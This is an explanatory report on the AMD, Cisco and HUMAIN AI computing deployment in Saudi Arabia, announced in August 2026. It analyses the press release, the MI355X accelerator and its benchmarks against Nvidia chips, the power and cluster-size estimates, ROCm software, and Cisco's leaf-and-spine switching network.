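# The AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN AI computing project in Saudi Arabia

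## What the three companies announced on 31 August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the American chip designer AMD, the American network-equipment maker Cisco and the Saudi artificial intelligence company HUMAIN announced that a new AI computing system was running in Saudi Arabia. It consists of AMD's Instinct MI355X chips, connected by a Cisco network, and HUMAIN rents it to customers inside the kingdom and abroad. The three companies also plan to install up to 250 megawatts (MW) of further equipment from 2027 and to reach up to one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, by 2030. They intend to do this through a joint venture that they said in November 2025 they would found and invest in.

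AMD (2026) published the announcement as a press release from Riyadh, and Cisco (2026) posted the same text on its site. The announcement came on the opening day of LEAP, a Riyadh technology fair scheduled for 31 August to 3 September, according to its organiser, Tahaluf (*LEAP 2026 to be held in Riyadh*). The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the news the same day. Much of the other coverage of the same event followed in September, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), for example, came out on the 2nd.

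### The companies and what each supplies

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched HUMAIN, the youngest of the three companies, on 12 May 2025. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the fund, and HUMAIN's business covers data centres, cloud computing, AI models and applications. PIF also gave it the job of streamlining data-centre initiatives and buying hardware. Its products include Humain Chat, a chatbot built on the Arabic-focused model Allam, and Humain One, a platform on which AI agents carry out office tasks for businesses.

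AMD is only one of HUMAIN's chip suppliers. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) reports that HUMAIN has announced a project of up to 500 MW with Nvidia, one of 200 MW with Qualcomm, and a plan with Amazon to run up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) gives the company's overall target as 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The joint venture with AMD and Cisco would account for a little over half of the 2030 target if it reached its full gigawatt.

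AMD designs processors that other firms manufacture. It supplies the running system with MI355X chips, which do the heavy arithmetic of AI, and EPYC central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in any server. For the 2027 phase, it is to supply the next generation, the MI400 Series, along with ROCm, its open software for programming these chips.

Cisco provides the network that lets the AMD chips work together on one task. Its N9000 Series equipment uses Cisco's own Silicon One chips, and optical components rated at 800 gigabits per second carry data between machines. Cisco is also due to provide "critical infrastructure" in the 2027 phase, which the companies do not define further. HUMAIN operates the system and sells access to it. Under the joint-venture plan AMD (2025) announced, HUMAIN also contributes the data-centre capacity.

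### What customers rent

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, and running it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An accelerator suits this arithmetic far better than a CPU because it performs thousands of similar calculations at once, while a CPU handles a modest number of varied tasks at a time. The most common accelerators descend from graphics chips and are still called GPUs (graphics processing units), and the two terms mean the same thing here.

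The companies present the Saudi system as suitable for both training and inference. In training, machines process large amounts of data and adjust a model's numerical parameters to improve its output. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model can occupy many accelerators for weeks on one job, and a slow link between them delays them all. Inference divides more easily into separate requests and continues for as long as people use the model.

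HUMAIN sells this capacity as "GPU-as-a-service", which means customers rent accelerators over a network, usually by time, instead of buying hardware. Providers quote prices in US dollars per GPU-hour, the unit that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* uses for its price indexes. For example, the American cloud provider Vultr offers the MI355X from $2.29 per GPU-hour on a 48-month contract, according to its *AMD MI355X*. At that rate, one accelerator costs about $1,670 for a 730-hour month and roughly $80,000 over the four years. HUMAIN's terms may be quite different.

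The companies also describe the project as a platform for "sovereign AI". The National explains AI sovereignty as a country's ability to run its digital infrastructure with less reliance on other nations. The release says customers should get more control over where their data is stored, how they adapt their models, and how they deploy and govern their AI systems. A Saudi ministry or bank, for example, could use large models without sending its records abroad.

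This independence is narrower than the word may suggest. The accelerators, CPUs and network all come from two American companies, and the US government controls the export of the chips. HUMAIN is also selling to customers outside Saudi Arabia. For them, the location is an argument against using the system, since work they send there leaves their own country.

### Why the plans are in megawatts

The companies measure the planned expansion by electrical power, as the industry generally does. A count of chips is a poor guide to a site's size over its lifetime, because operators replace accelerators every few years and a new generation may do several times the work of the old one. The power supply lasts longer and is harder to enlarge. The European technology-policy think tank interface estimates that large AI clusters need hundreds of megawatts at a single site, and it expects energy to become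 a central constraint on building them.

Saudi Arabia's data centres had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official Saudi figures that Hancock cites. An additional 250 MW would be more than half of that total, and 1 GW would be more than twice as much.

The comparison is rough because the companies do not say what their megawatt figures include. The 250 MW may cover only the computers or the whole site, including cooling, backup batteries and other equipment. Cooling accounts for about 7% of electricity use at efficient large data centres and over 30% at less efficient ones, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*.

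Engineers express the gap as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole site ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every unit of electricity went to the computers. The IEA's world average is 1.41 and it projects a fall to 1.29, as reported in IIR's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration. Applied to the Saudi plan, the average of 1.41 gives these results:

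| If "250 MW" means | Power for the computers | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site | about 177 MW | 250 MW |
| The computers alone | 250 MW | about 353 MW |

So the computers-only reading implies 41% more computing equipment than the whole-site reading. A new site built for AI would probably be more efficient than the world average, which would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

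Operators hold some electrical capacity in reserve in case equipment fails. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 477* (2026) points out that PUE does not measure how much of a site's supply remains for computing after that reserve is set aside. A site with 250 MW available may also draw much less for much of the year, so IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) has separate data for installed capacity, PUE, load factor (the share of capacity in use over time) and electricity consumption.

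The number 250 can also cause confusion because it appears in several HUMAIN announcements. At the same fair, HUMAIN and the American cloud company Together AI announced a new 250 MW data centre, which Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* treats as a separate agreement. Arab News mentions 250 MW under development with Al-Moammar Information Systems, and a venture with the Saudi firm Center3 that is also due to start at 250 MW. The release does not connect any of these projects with the AMD and Cisco plan.

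### What the release leaves out

The companies disclosed more about the equipment they plan to install than about the equipment already running. The 2027 phase has a maximum size, a chip generation and an approximate date. For the live system the release contains:

- no number of accelerators;
- no figure for the power in use;
- no location more exact than Saudi Arabia;
- no customer's name;
- no price;
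- no statement of who owns the equipment.

It also doesn't say when service began. Without the number of accelerators or the power they draw, an outsider cannot tell whether the live system is a small first installation or a substantial part of the promised gigawatt. Middle East AI News reported that, at the fair, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su called the system the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, and HUMAIN's chief executive Tareq Amin spoke of deploying 13,000 AMD GPUs during the year.

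The release does not make clear who owns the running cluster, but HUMAIN may well own it by itself. The companies expressly place only the 2027 equipment in the joint venture, and they describe the live system as something HUMAIN delivers to its own customers. The joint venture's first phase, as AMD described it in November 2025, was also to use a different chip, the MI450. Evertiq, however, credited the running system to the joint venture in its headline, and the phrase "next phase" in the release could support that reading, since it implies an earlier phase.

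The evidence that the system is in use comes from the companies themselves. AMD repeated the statement in *LEAP 2026*, an article on its website, and the press coverage relies mainly on the release and the executives' comments. The release doesn't quote any customers about using the service. Middle East AI News considers the launch a stronger sign of real demand than capacity figures alone. A working service is better evidence than a plan, but the companies could truthfully say it was "serving customers" if it had only two small clients.

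### Statements of fact and statements about the future

The release describes both how things stood on 31 August 2026 and what the companies intend or expect, often in neighbouring sentences.

| Subject | Wording in the release | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The MI355X system | "now live" and "serving HUMAIN customers" | A statement of present fact |
| Customers' control of data and models | The platform "will give" it | A promise about the service |
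| The 2027 phase | "plan to deploy up to 250 MW" | An intention, with a maximum and no minimum |
| Its first capacity | "expected to start coming online" in the second half of 2027 | A forecast for the start, with no date for completion |
| The joint venture | "remains on track to deploy up to 1 GW" by 2030 | The companies' own view of their progress |

"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a deployment of 60 MW would be consistent with a plan for up to 250 MW, though few readers would take the headline that way. "On track" has meaning only against a schedule, and the release contains no yearly targets between the 2027 phase and 2030. The companies also attribute the expansion to "strong customer demand" but give no orders, contracts or usage figures.

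The distinction has legal weight in the United States, where the shares of AMD and Cisco trade. Both companies end the release with a cautionary statement that its forward-looking parts may turn out wrong. AMD lists the 1 GW plan among those parts and invokes the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the Act's "safe harbour", set out in the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as such and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the result. Brinker (2012) explains in *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”* that a company also avoids liability for a false forecast if the forecast was immaterial or the company did not actually know it was false.

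AMD and Cisco took on more legal risk by saying that the MI355X system was "now live" on 31 August than by forecasting "up to 1 GW", which is some reason to trust the first claim more. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits companies' liability only for forward-looking statements. If the joint venture had built only 300 MW by 2030, an investor who bought AMD shares because of the 1 GW forecast would therefore have difficulty suing over it.

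The notices are routine and do not mean that the companies doubt their plans. Much of AMD's list of risks, which includes currency movements and climate change, would fit any AMD announcement. But the first item is government action such as export regulations and licensing requirements, which is directly relevant to a project that ships American chips to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN, which has not yet listed its shares, added no cautionary statement of its own.

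Cisco's notice lists the "consummation" of the joint venture, meaning the completion of the deal that creates it, among matters still in the future. Cisco's lawyers may simply have copied the word from an earlier document. Read literally, it leaves open whether the joint venture had been legally completed by the day the three companies described it as on track.

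## The AMD MI355X accelerators now running in Saudi Arabia

The three companies have published little about the live system, but AMD has documented the chip inside it thoroughly. AMD's product page lists a launch date of 12 June 2025 for the Instinct MI355X, more than fourteen months before the companies announced the Saudi system. The chip's specifications and a number that HUMAIN's chief executive gave at the fair allow a rough estimate of how large the installation could be.

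### How the chip works

An MI355X consists of many small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in a single package. Eight of them do the arithmetic and sit on top of two larger chiplets that handle memory and communication, with eight stacks of memory alongside. In its architecture paper, AMD says it divides the work this way because of cost. Arithmetic circuits benefit from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's newest manufacturing process, but caches and connections barely shrink with it, so AMD makes those on an older, cheaper process. Each arithmetic chiplet has 36 compute units, of which AMD uses 32, so a chiplet with a few defective units can still go into a product.

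The 256 active compute units contain 1,024 matrix cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In 8-bit arithmetic each unit can complete 8,192 operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 2.4 billion cycles per second:

256 units × 8,192 operations × 2.4 billion cycles ≈ 5 million billion operations per second

AMD's published peak for the MI355X is 5 petaflops for 8-bit numbers. The chip would reach that speed only if every unit were busy in every cycle, which no real program achieves. The US government uses peak figures like this when deciding which chips need an export licence.

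Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* calls the design a modest update of its predecessor, aimed mainly at speeding up low-precision matrix arithmetic. In exchange, AMD halved the rate per compute unit for 64-bit matrix arithmetic, which matters for some scientific simulations but hardly at all for running a chatbot.

The chip uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor. Eight stacks of 36 GB make 288 GB, and the chip can read them at up to 8 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes at least 0.036 seconds. Read speed matters for inference because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all the parameters that token uses. If a model filled the entire memory and used every parameter for each token, a single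 user could get at most about 28 tokens per second, however fast the chip did the arithmetic.

Operators get around this limit by serving many users together, so that each read of the parameters is shared among them. In 8-bit arithmetic, the MI355X can perform about 630 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte. Each 8-bit parameter fills one byte and takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore has to work on roughly 315 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With fewer tokens, memory speed limits its output, and much of its advertised arithmetic capacity goes unused.

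The MI355X can draw up to 1,400 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Server makers cool it by pumping liquid through metal plates fitted to the chips. AMD says the liquid can be as warm as 43°C when it enters. AMD also makes a 1,000-watt air-cooled version, the MI350X. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis objects that the MI355X uses 1.4 times as much power as the MI350X for less than 10% more speed on paper. AMD's published peaks are consistent with this: with 16-bit numbers, the MI355X reaches 2.5 petaflops and the MI350X reaches 2.3. AMD says the extra power helps the chip maintain its speed through long, heavy jobs, which peak figures don't measure. Liquid cooling also allows 128 chips in one rack, twice as many as air cooling.

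AMD mounts eight MI355X chips on one board, which goes into a server with CPUs. Each chip links directly to the other seven, and AMD counts their memories as one pool of 2.3 terabytes, but a chip can access its own memory much faster than the others'. A chip's seven links together carry 538 GB per second in one direction, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*, about a fifteenth of the speed of its own memory. Data going beyond the eight chips crosses the Cisco network. An operator can also divide a chip into as many as eight parts with 36 GB of memory each, which is useful for renting to customers with small models.

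### Why fewer bits make inference faster

A computer stores a fractional number as a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a mantissa that holds its digits. AI models tolerate low-precision numbers well because each output is the sum of many small contributions, whose rounding errors partly cancel. Halving the number of bits per number halves the memory a model needs and doubles the number of parameters the chip can fetch per second. The multiplying circuits also become smaller, so designers can fit more of them on the chip.

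| Format | Bits per value | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Peak speed of one MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 petaflops |
| FP8 | 8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 5.0 petaflops |
| MXFP6 | 6 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 10.1 petaflops |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10.1 petaflops |

With only four bits per value, MXFP4 can express just eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. Most parameters of a language model are far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero. The "MX" stands for microscaling, which solves this problem by giving every block of 32 values a shared 8-bit scale.

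If a block's scale is 1/256, a parameter of 0.0100 is 2.56 times the scale. The nearest available value is 3, so the chip calculates with 3/256, or about 0.0117. That 17% error is large for one number but often acceptable across billions of them. Earlier 8-bit methods used one scale for a whole table of parameters, so a few unusually large values could reduce the precision of all the rest. Microscaling limits this effect to a block of 32 values. The shared scale adds a quarter of a bit per value.

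The MI355X has the same peak arithmetic speed in the six-bit MXFP6 format as in the four-bit MXFP4. A customer whose model loses too much accuracy at four bits can therefore move to six at the same peak speed, though the model will take up almost 50% more memory.

AMD also publishes figures "with sparsity" that are twice as high, but they apply only if half the values are zero in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Most large language models in use do not meet that condition, so the dense figures in the table are the better guide.

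### How many chips one large model needs

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has roughly 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. It uses only about 49 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts ("experts"). This reduces computation but not memory use, since the next token may need different experts and all of them must therefore stay loaded in memory.

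The memory required is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The table compares the MI355X with Nvidia's B200, a rival chip with 192 GB of memory. The MX rows include the quarter-bit per parameter for the shared scale.

| Format | Memory for the parameters | Minimum MI355X chips | Minimum B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 3,200 GB | 12 | 17 |
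| MXFP8 (8-bit with shared scales) | 1,650 GB | 6 | 9 |
| MXFP6 | 1,250 GB | 5 | 7 |
| MXFP4 | 850 GB | 3 | 5 |

The 8-bit row shows the practical value of AMD's larger memory. One server with eight MI355X chips holds the model with about 650 GB to spare. A server with eight B200s has only 1,536 GB, which is too little, so the operator must add a second server or store the model at lower precision. At four bits, the model fits on either server, so AMD's advantage is smaller. Nvidia's later B300 has about as much memory as the MI355X.

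Real deployments need more memory than the model itself takes up. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a prompt, and this KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the coding-agent sessions that SemiAnalysis replayed on DeepSeek V4 models, half of the inputs were longer than about 88,000 tokens and 1% were longer than 675,000. Three MI355X chips would have only 14 GB left for the cache after loading the model in MXFP4. Four would have about 300 GB, and a server could then run two copies of the model, each on four chips.

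### How large the running cluster may be

Middle East AI News paraphrases Lisa Su as saying that the cluster is AMD's largest for inference outside the United States, and Tareq Amin as saying that it has 13,000 GPUs. These are the two public statements on the cluster's size. MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online* repeats both but cites Middle East AI News as its source, so it does not independently confirm them.

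Su ranked the cluster without giving its size. The ranking excludes all clusters in the United States and any that AMD considers to be for training. It is hard to infer even a minimum size from the ranking without knowing how large AMD's other clusters abroad are.

Amin's figure is for all of 2026, and four months of the year remained on 31 August, so some of the 13,000 chips may not yet have been installed or even delivered. It is also unclear from the paraphrase whether all of them are MI355X chips or belong to this cluster. On the same day, HUMAIN and AMD launched "AI in a Box", a packaged system with AMD Instinct GPUs for Saudi companies starting out with AI, and Amin may have counted those GPUs too. The figure of 13,000 is therefore probably an upper limit for the cluster that was live in August, unless HUMAIN had already installed many AMD chips in it before 2026.

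If all 13,000 were MI355X chips in eight-chip servers, the totals would be:

- 13,000 ÷ 8 = 1,625 servers;
- 13,000 × 1.4 kW = 18.2 MW for the accelerators alone at full power;
- 13,000 × 288 GB = about 3.7 petabytes of HBM;
- 13,000 × 5.03 petaflops = about 65 exaflops of peak speed in FP8, or 131 exaflops in MXFP4.

An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. A vendor could advertise the same machines as having 262 exaflops with sparsity, while they would have 33 with dense FP16 arithmetic. An exaflop figure without a number format is therefore of little use for comparing clusters. At four chips per copy, 13,000 chips could hold 3,250 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

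The CPUs, network cards and cooling that support the accelerators also use power. SemiAnalysis assumes 2.09 kW per MI355X, including a share of all these. AMD's architecture paper describes a 200 kW rack with 128 chips, or 1.56 kW per chip. That rack figure excludes the building's cooling plant, so in the last row of the table it is multiplied by the world-average PUE of 1.41.

| Assumption | Per chip | 13,000 chips |
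|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 1.40 kW | 18.2 MW |
| AMD's full rack, without site cooling | 1.56 kW | 20.3 MW |
| SemiAnalysis' figure with overheads | 2.09 kW | 27.2 MW |
| AMD's full rack × 1.41 | 2.20 kW | 28.6 MW |

A site for 13,000 chips would need about 27 to 29 MW. Even this upper estimate is less than 3% of the gigawatt the partners want by 2030, and about 11% of the maximum for the 2027 phase. The estimate scales with the number of chips, and every 1,000 chips require 125 servers and a little over 2 MW.

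### Measured speed against Nvidia's chips

The best-known speed comparison is MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Chipmakers and their partners run the tests on their own machines and submit the results, which other participants review. This review makes outright false numbers unlikely, but each company chooses which models and system sizes to enter.

For the MLPerf inference round of 1 April 2026, AMD submitted results for a server with eight MI355X chips running Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, in MXFP4. In the "server" test, requests arrive at irregular intervals and the machine must respond within a time limit. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports 100,282 tokens per second in this test. That is 93% of the 107,317 that Digital Today reports for eight of Nvidia's B300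 chips. According to StorageReview, AMD reached 92% of Nvidia's speed in the "offline" test, where all requests are available at the start, and 104% in the "interactive" test, which has stricter time limits.

The results are close, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and takes up less than 40 GB in MXFP4. It fits on a single MI355X, so the test is weak evidence of how well the chips work together on one big model. The same is true of AMD's larger run in that round, where most of the work needed no communication between servers. The 87 chips in that run produced 1,016,375 tokens per second, or about 11,700 per chip, which is 7% below the rate in the eight-chip server.

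The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that the three big chipmakers' entries in the April round are only partly comparable because they used different models, scenarios and system sizes. For example, NVIDIA's reported 2.49 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 can't be meaningfully compared with AMD's one million on Llama 2.

MLCommons published the next inference round on 16 September, two weeks after the Saudi announcement. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355X chips came first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server tests. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems had 288 chips, so the AMD cluster had 78% more, and its win does not mean that one MI355X is faster than one Nvidia chip. The result does show that hundreds of MI355X chips can work productively on a 671-billion-parameter model, which is closer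 to HUMAIN's situation than an eight-chip test. A partner probably submitted the 512-chip run, because AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* credits partners with record results and describes only one multi-server run from the round, which used 72 chips on another model.

In the same round, Nvidia's GB300 led on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, among both 8-chip and 72-chip systems, while AMD's hardware beat Nvidia's GB200 on Llama 2 70B.

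In July 2026 Signal65, a testing firm that had worked with AMD on a 2025 study, compared eight-chip MI355X and B200 servers. *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) reports that the MI355X ran at 1.30 times the B200's speed on GPT-OSS-120B, 1.27 times on the Chinese model Qwen3-Next-80B and 0.86 times on Kimi-K2.6, also Chinese. On Kimi, the AMD chip was faster when many users sent requests at once. The GPT-OSS-120B test used each company's own inference software, while the other two used the same open-source program on both chips. The Qwen result is therefore more informative than the GPT-OSS-120B result for a customer who runs standard software.

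SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX, continuously and on newer models. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) extended it in February to multi-server MI355X systems. For its August test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis replayed real sessions of coding agents. Until 21 August, the MI355X running the inference program SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar. An update to vLLM then put the B200 ahead. The B200 running SGLang and the newer B300 were already ahead of the MI355X. Because SemiAnalysis assumes a lower rental price for the MI355X, the chip was slower than the B200 even when they matched on performance per dollar.

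There is less evidence about training. AMD's own entries in the June 2026 MLPerf training round covered fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and training two smaller models, one for text and one for images. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), Nvidia's own account of the 16 November round, reports that only Nvidia's platform had results on every test. HUMAIN also offers its cluster for training, but Su's description of it as an inference cluster better fits the chip's published strengths.

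### ROCm and the gap between peak and achieved speed

AMD's best-tuned results are still far below the chip's peak. On Llama 2 70B each MI355X generated about 12,500 tokens per second. A token takes roughly two operations per parameter, which gives

12,500 tokens × 70 billion parameters × 2 ≈ 1.75 petaflops

or about 17% of the 10.1-petaflop peak in MXFP4. The true share is higher, because the benchmark counts only the tokens a model writes and the chip also has to process the prompts. Some of the shortfall comes from waiting for memory, and some depends on software.

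Several layers of software lie between a customer's model and the chip. Developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch. A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang groups users' requests and divides the work among chips. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation on the hardware. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, provides the compilers, mathematical libraries and many of the kernels. Most of ROCm is open source, so an operator like HUMAIN can inspect and change that code.

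Better kernels can make a chip much faster. Between February and May 2026, software updates and a different way of splitting the model among chips raised the MI355X's best speed on the Chinese model Qwen3.5 from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*. AMD (2026) reports an improvement of more than 100 times on DeepSeek V4 in less than a month. This is an achievement, but it also means that early users of the model got less than a hundredth of the speed that the same chip delivered a few weeks later, so customers who want to run each new model in its first week have reason to be wary.

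The gap tends to widen when operators combine optimisations. Large services may assign some chips to reading prompts and others to writing answers, spread a model's experts over dozens of chips, and use low-precision numbers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a commentary on the February tests, describes AMD's results as strong with individual techniques but much weaker when they are combined. In 8-bit tests that separated prompt reading from answer writing, the MI355X outperformed the B200 at some moderate response speeds.

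Part of this disadvantage comes from the hardware, so ROCm cannot remove it. Nvidia's NVL72 rack directly links 72 chips, each with 900 GB per second of bandwidth in each direction. The MI355X has 538 GB per second in each direction and links directly to only seven other chips, so a model spread across more than eight chips depends on the slower network between servers.

In August, SemiAnalysis still found that AMD's chip compared best when each user got fast answers and total output was modest. It fell behind at high output, where AMD's kernels for spreading experts across chips needed more work. Signal65 had found the opposite with Kimi-K2.6, on which the MI355X did better under heavy load. The tests used different models and kinds of requests, and neither result necessarily applies to what HUMAIN's customers run.

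Speed also depends on the engine. With AMD's own engine, ATOM, the MI355X completed DeepSeek V4 Pro requests faster than the B200 running vLLM. But SemiAnalysis reports that most AI laboratories do not want to use ATOM in production, and the MI355X is slower with vLLM on a single server. If HUMAIN rents out bare accelerators, customers who install vLLM themselves may not reach AMD's best published speeds. A ready-made service that HUMAIN tunes with AMD's engineers could come closer.

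### The MI355X's successor

AMD presented the MI355X's successor, the MI455X, in July 2026, about five weeks before the Saudi announcement. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) describes it as replacing the MI355X at the top of AMD's range, although Middle East AI News still called the MI355X AMD's current flagship on 31 August. According to AMD, the MI455X has four times the peak speed in MXFP4 and MXFP8. Its rack links 72 chips directly, while MI355X servers link eight. About 45 racks, or 3,250 chips, would match the peak speed of 13,000 MI355X chips in those formats. The MI455X belongs to the MI400 Series, which the partners plan to install from 2027.

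Nvidia also has a newer system, Vera Rubin, which was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September inference round, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The GB300 was already ahead of the MI355X on some models. HUMAIN will have to price its capacity against these newer machines. However, the MI355X came to Saudi Arabia after a year of software work, and its first months on DeepSeek V4 suggest how much slower a chip can be before that work is done.

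## The Cisco network that connects the accelerators

Cisco's switches form the back-end network, which carries data between the eight-chip MI355X servers. Data centres usually have a separate front-end network for users' requests and storage, but the companies have not described HUMAIN's.

### Why training needs a fast network

When many accelerators train one model, operators commonly give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. At every step, each group calculates corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients. The groups must then average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical.

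Suppose each eight-chip server trains a copy of a model with 70 billion parameters. In 16-bit numbers the gradients take up 140 GB. The eight chips divide them, so each handles 17.5 GB and averages it with its counterparts in the other servers. The usual method requires each chip to send about twice its share, or 35 GB. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second:

35 GB ÷ 50 GB per second = 0.7 seconds

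If a faulty cable cuts one chip's link to 100 Gb/s, the exchange takes 2.8 seconds, and every other chip in the job waits for it. In a job with 8,000 chips, the extra 2.1 seconds waste about 4.7 GPU-hours per step, worth roughly $11 at Vultr's price of $2.29 per GPU-hour, and a long training run has many thousands of steps. In practice, software avoids part of the delay by sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others.

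Inference puts much less strain on the network than training does. A copy of the model often fits in one server, and a text prompt and its answer may be only a few kilobytes. A slow link then delays only the requests on that server. Inference needs more from the network if the operator spreads a model over several servers, or assigns some chips to processing prompts and others to generating answers. In the second case, the KV cache has to move between servers, and sending a 10 GB cache at 400 Gb/s would add 0.2 seconds to the user's wait for the first word. Lisa Su called the Saudi system an inference cluster, so its network may carry far lighter traffic than that of a training cluster of the same size.

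### Switch chips, switches and optics

The release from AMD and its partners does not specify the models of the Silicon One chips, N9000 switches or 800G optics. Networks carry data in small units called packets. A switch chip reads each packet's destination address and forwards the packet through the right port.

Switches in the N9000 series use different chips, so the series name does not identify which chip HUMAIN has. Cisco (2026) lists 64 ports of 800 Gb/s in its data sheet for one model, the N9364E-SG2. The N9364E-SP2R has the same ports but uses the Silicon One P200 chip, according to Cisco. In February 2026, the company also announced the G300 chip, which Cisco (2026) said would power new N9000 systems.

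| Switch or chip | Ports at full speed | Capacity in each direction | Memory for waiting packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| N9364E-SG2 switch | 64 × 800 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | 256 MB |
| N9364E-SP2R switch (P200 chip) | 64 × 800 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | 144 MB, plus 16 GB of HBM |
| G300 chip | 64 × 1,600 Gb/s | 102.4 Tb/s | size not published in the data sheet |

Cisco advertises the N9364E-SP2R with 102.4 Tb/s, but its 64 ports of 800 Gb/s add up to half of that, so the figure must count traffic in both directions. The G300 is twice as fast as the N9364E-SP2R, but it is the least likely of the three to be in the running cluster. The news aggregator AiSeek's *Cisco Advances High-Speed Data Center Silicon to 102.4T* (2026) reports that Cisco was offering customers samples of the G300 design in October, after the Saudi system had gone live. Either of the 800 Gb/s switches would fit the release's wording.

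The N9364E-SG2 is under 9 cm high and typically draws 995 watts, less than one MI355X at full power. It has 64 ports that each run at 800 Gb/s. An operator can split each port into two 400 Gb/s links or eight 100 Gb/s links, for a total of 128 or 512 links.

Copper cables carry such speeds over only a few metres, so longer links use optical fibre. A plug-in module at each end turns electrical signals into light and back, and an 800G module carries 100 GB per second each way. These modules use a noticeable share of a network's power. Converge Digest reports that Cisco's newer 800G "linear" modules need up to 50% less power, which cuts the whole switch's power use by about 30%. The companies don't say whether HUMAIN uses the linear modules.

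### How data crosses a leaf-and-spine network

No switch has enough ports for thousands of accelerators, so operators arrange many switches in tiers. TechInformed notes that N9000 switches typically serve as leaves, which connect to the servers, and as spines, which connect the leaves. In a two-tier network every leaf has a link to every spine. Data from one accelerator to another takes this route:

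1. The sender's network card cuts the data into packets and passes them to its leaf switch.
2. If the receiver is on the same leaf, the switch delivers the packets directly.
3. Otherwise the leaf sends them up to one of the spines.
4. The spine passes them down to the receiver's leaf, which delivers them.

Data travelling between any two accelerators therefore passes through at most three switches. A network is "non-blocking" if each leaf has as much capacity towards the spines as towards the servers. All the accelerators can then send data at full speed at the same time, provided the traffic spreads evenly over the spines.

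Spreading traffic evenly across network links is difficult in AI clusters. An ordinary Ethernet switch chooses a path by applying a formula to each packet's addresses, so all packets of one transfer take the same path and arrive in order. This works well with millions of small transfers, because the differences average out, but AI training produces a few enormous ones. If a switch assigns four such transfers to four links at random, the chance that each gets its own link is 24 in 256, or about 9%. Otherwise, at least two transfers share a link and run at half speed or less, while at least one other link is idle.

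Cisco's switches can route traffic according to how busy each link is, which Cisco calls dynamic load balancing. The G300 data sheet (Cisco, 2026) lists three versions, in which the chip moves whole transfers, moves bursts within a transfer, or sprays individual packets over all available paths. Spraying balances the load best, but the receiving network card must be able to handle packets that arrive out of order.

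Load balancing does not help when many accelerators send to the same one. If ten chips each send at 400 Gb/s to a single 400 Gb/s port, nine tenths of the data has to wait in the switch. The N9364E-SG2's 256 MB buffer would fill in about 0.6 milliseconds. Traditional Ethernet would then discard packets, and the senders would have to resend them. AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory. Lost packets can slow RDMA badly, so these clusters try to avoid them.

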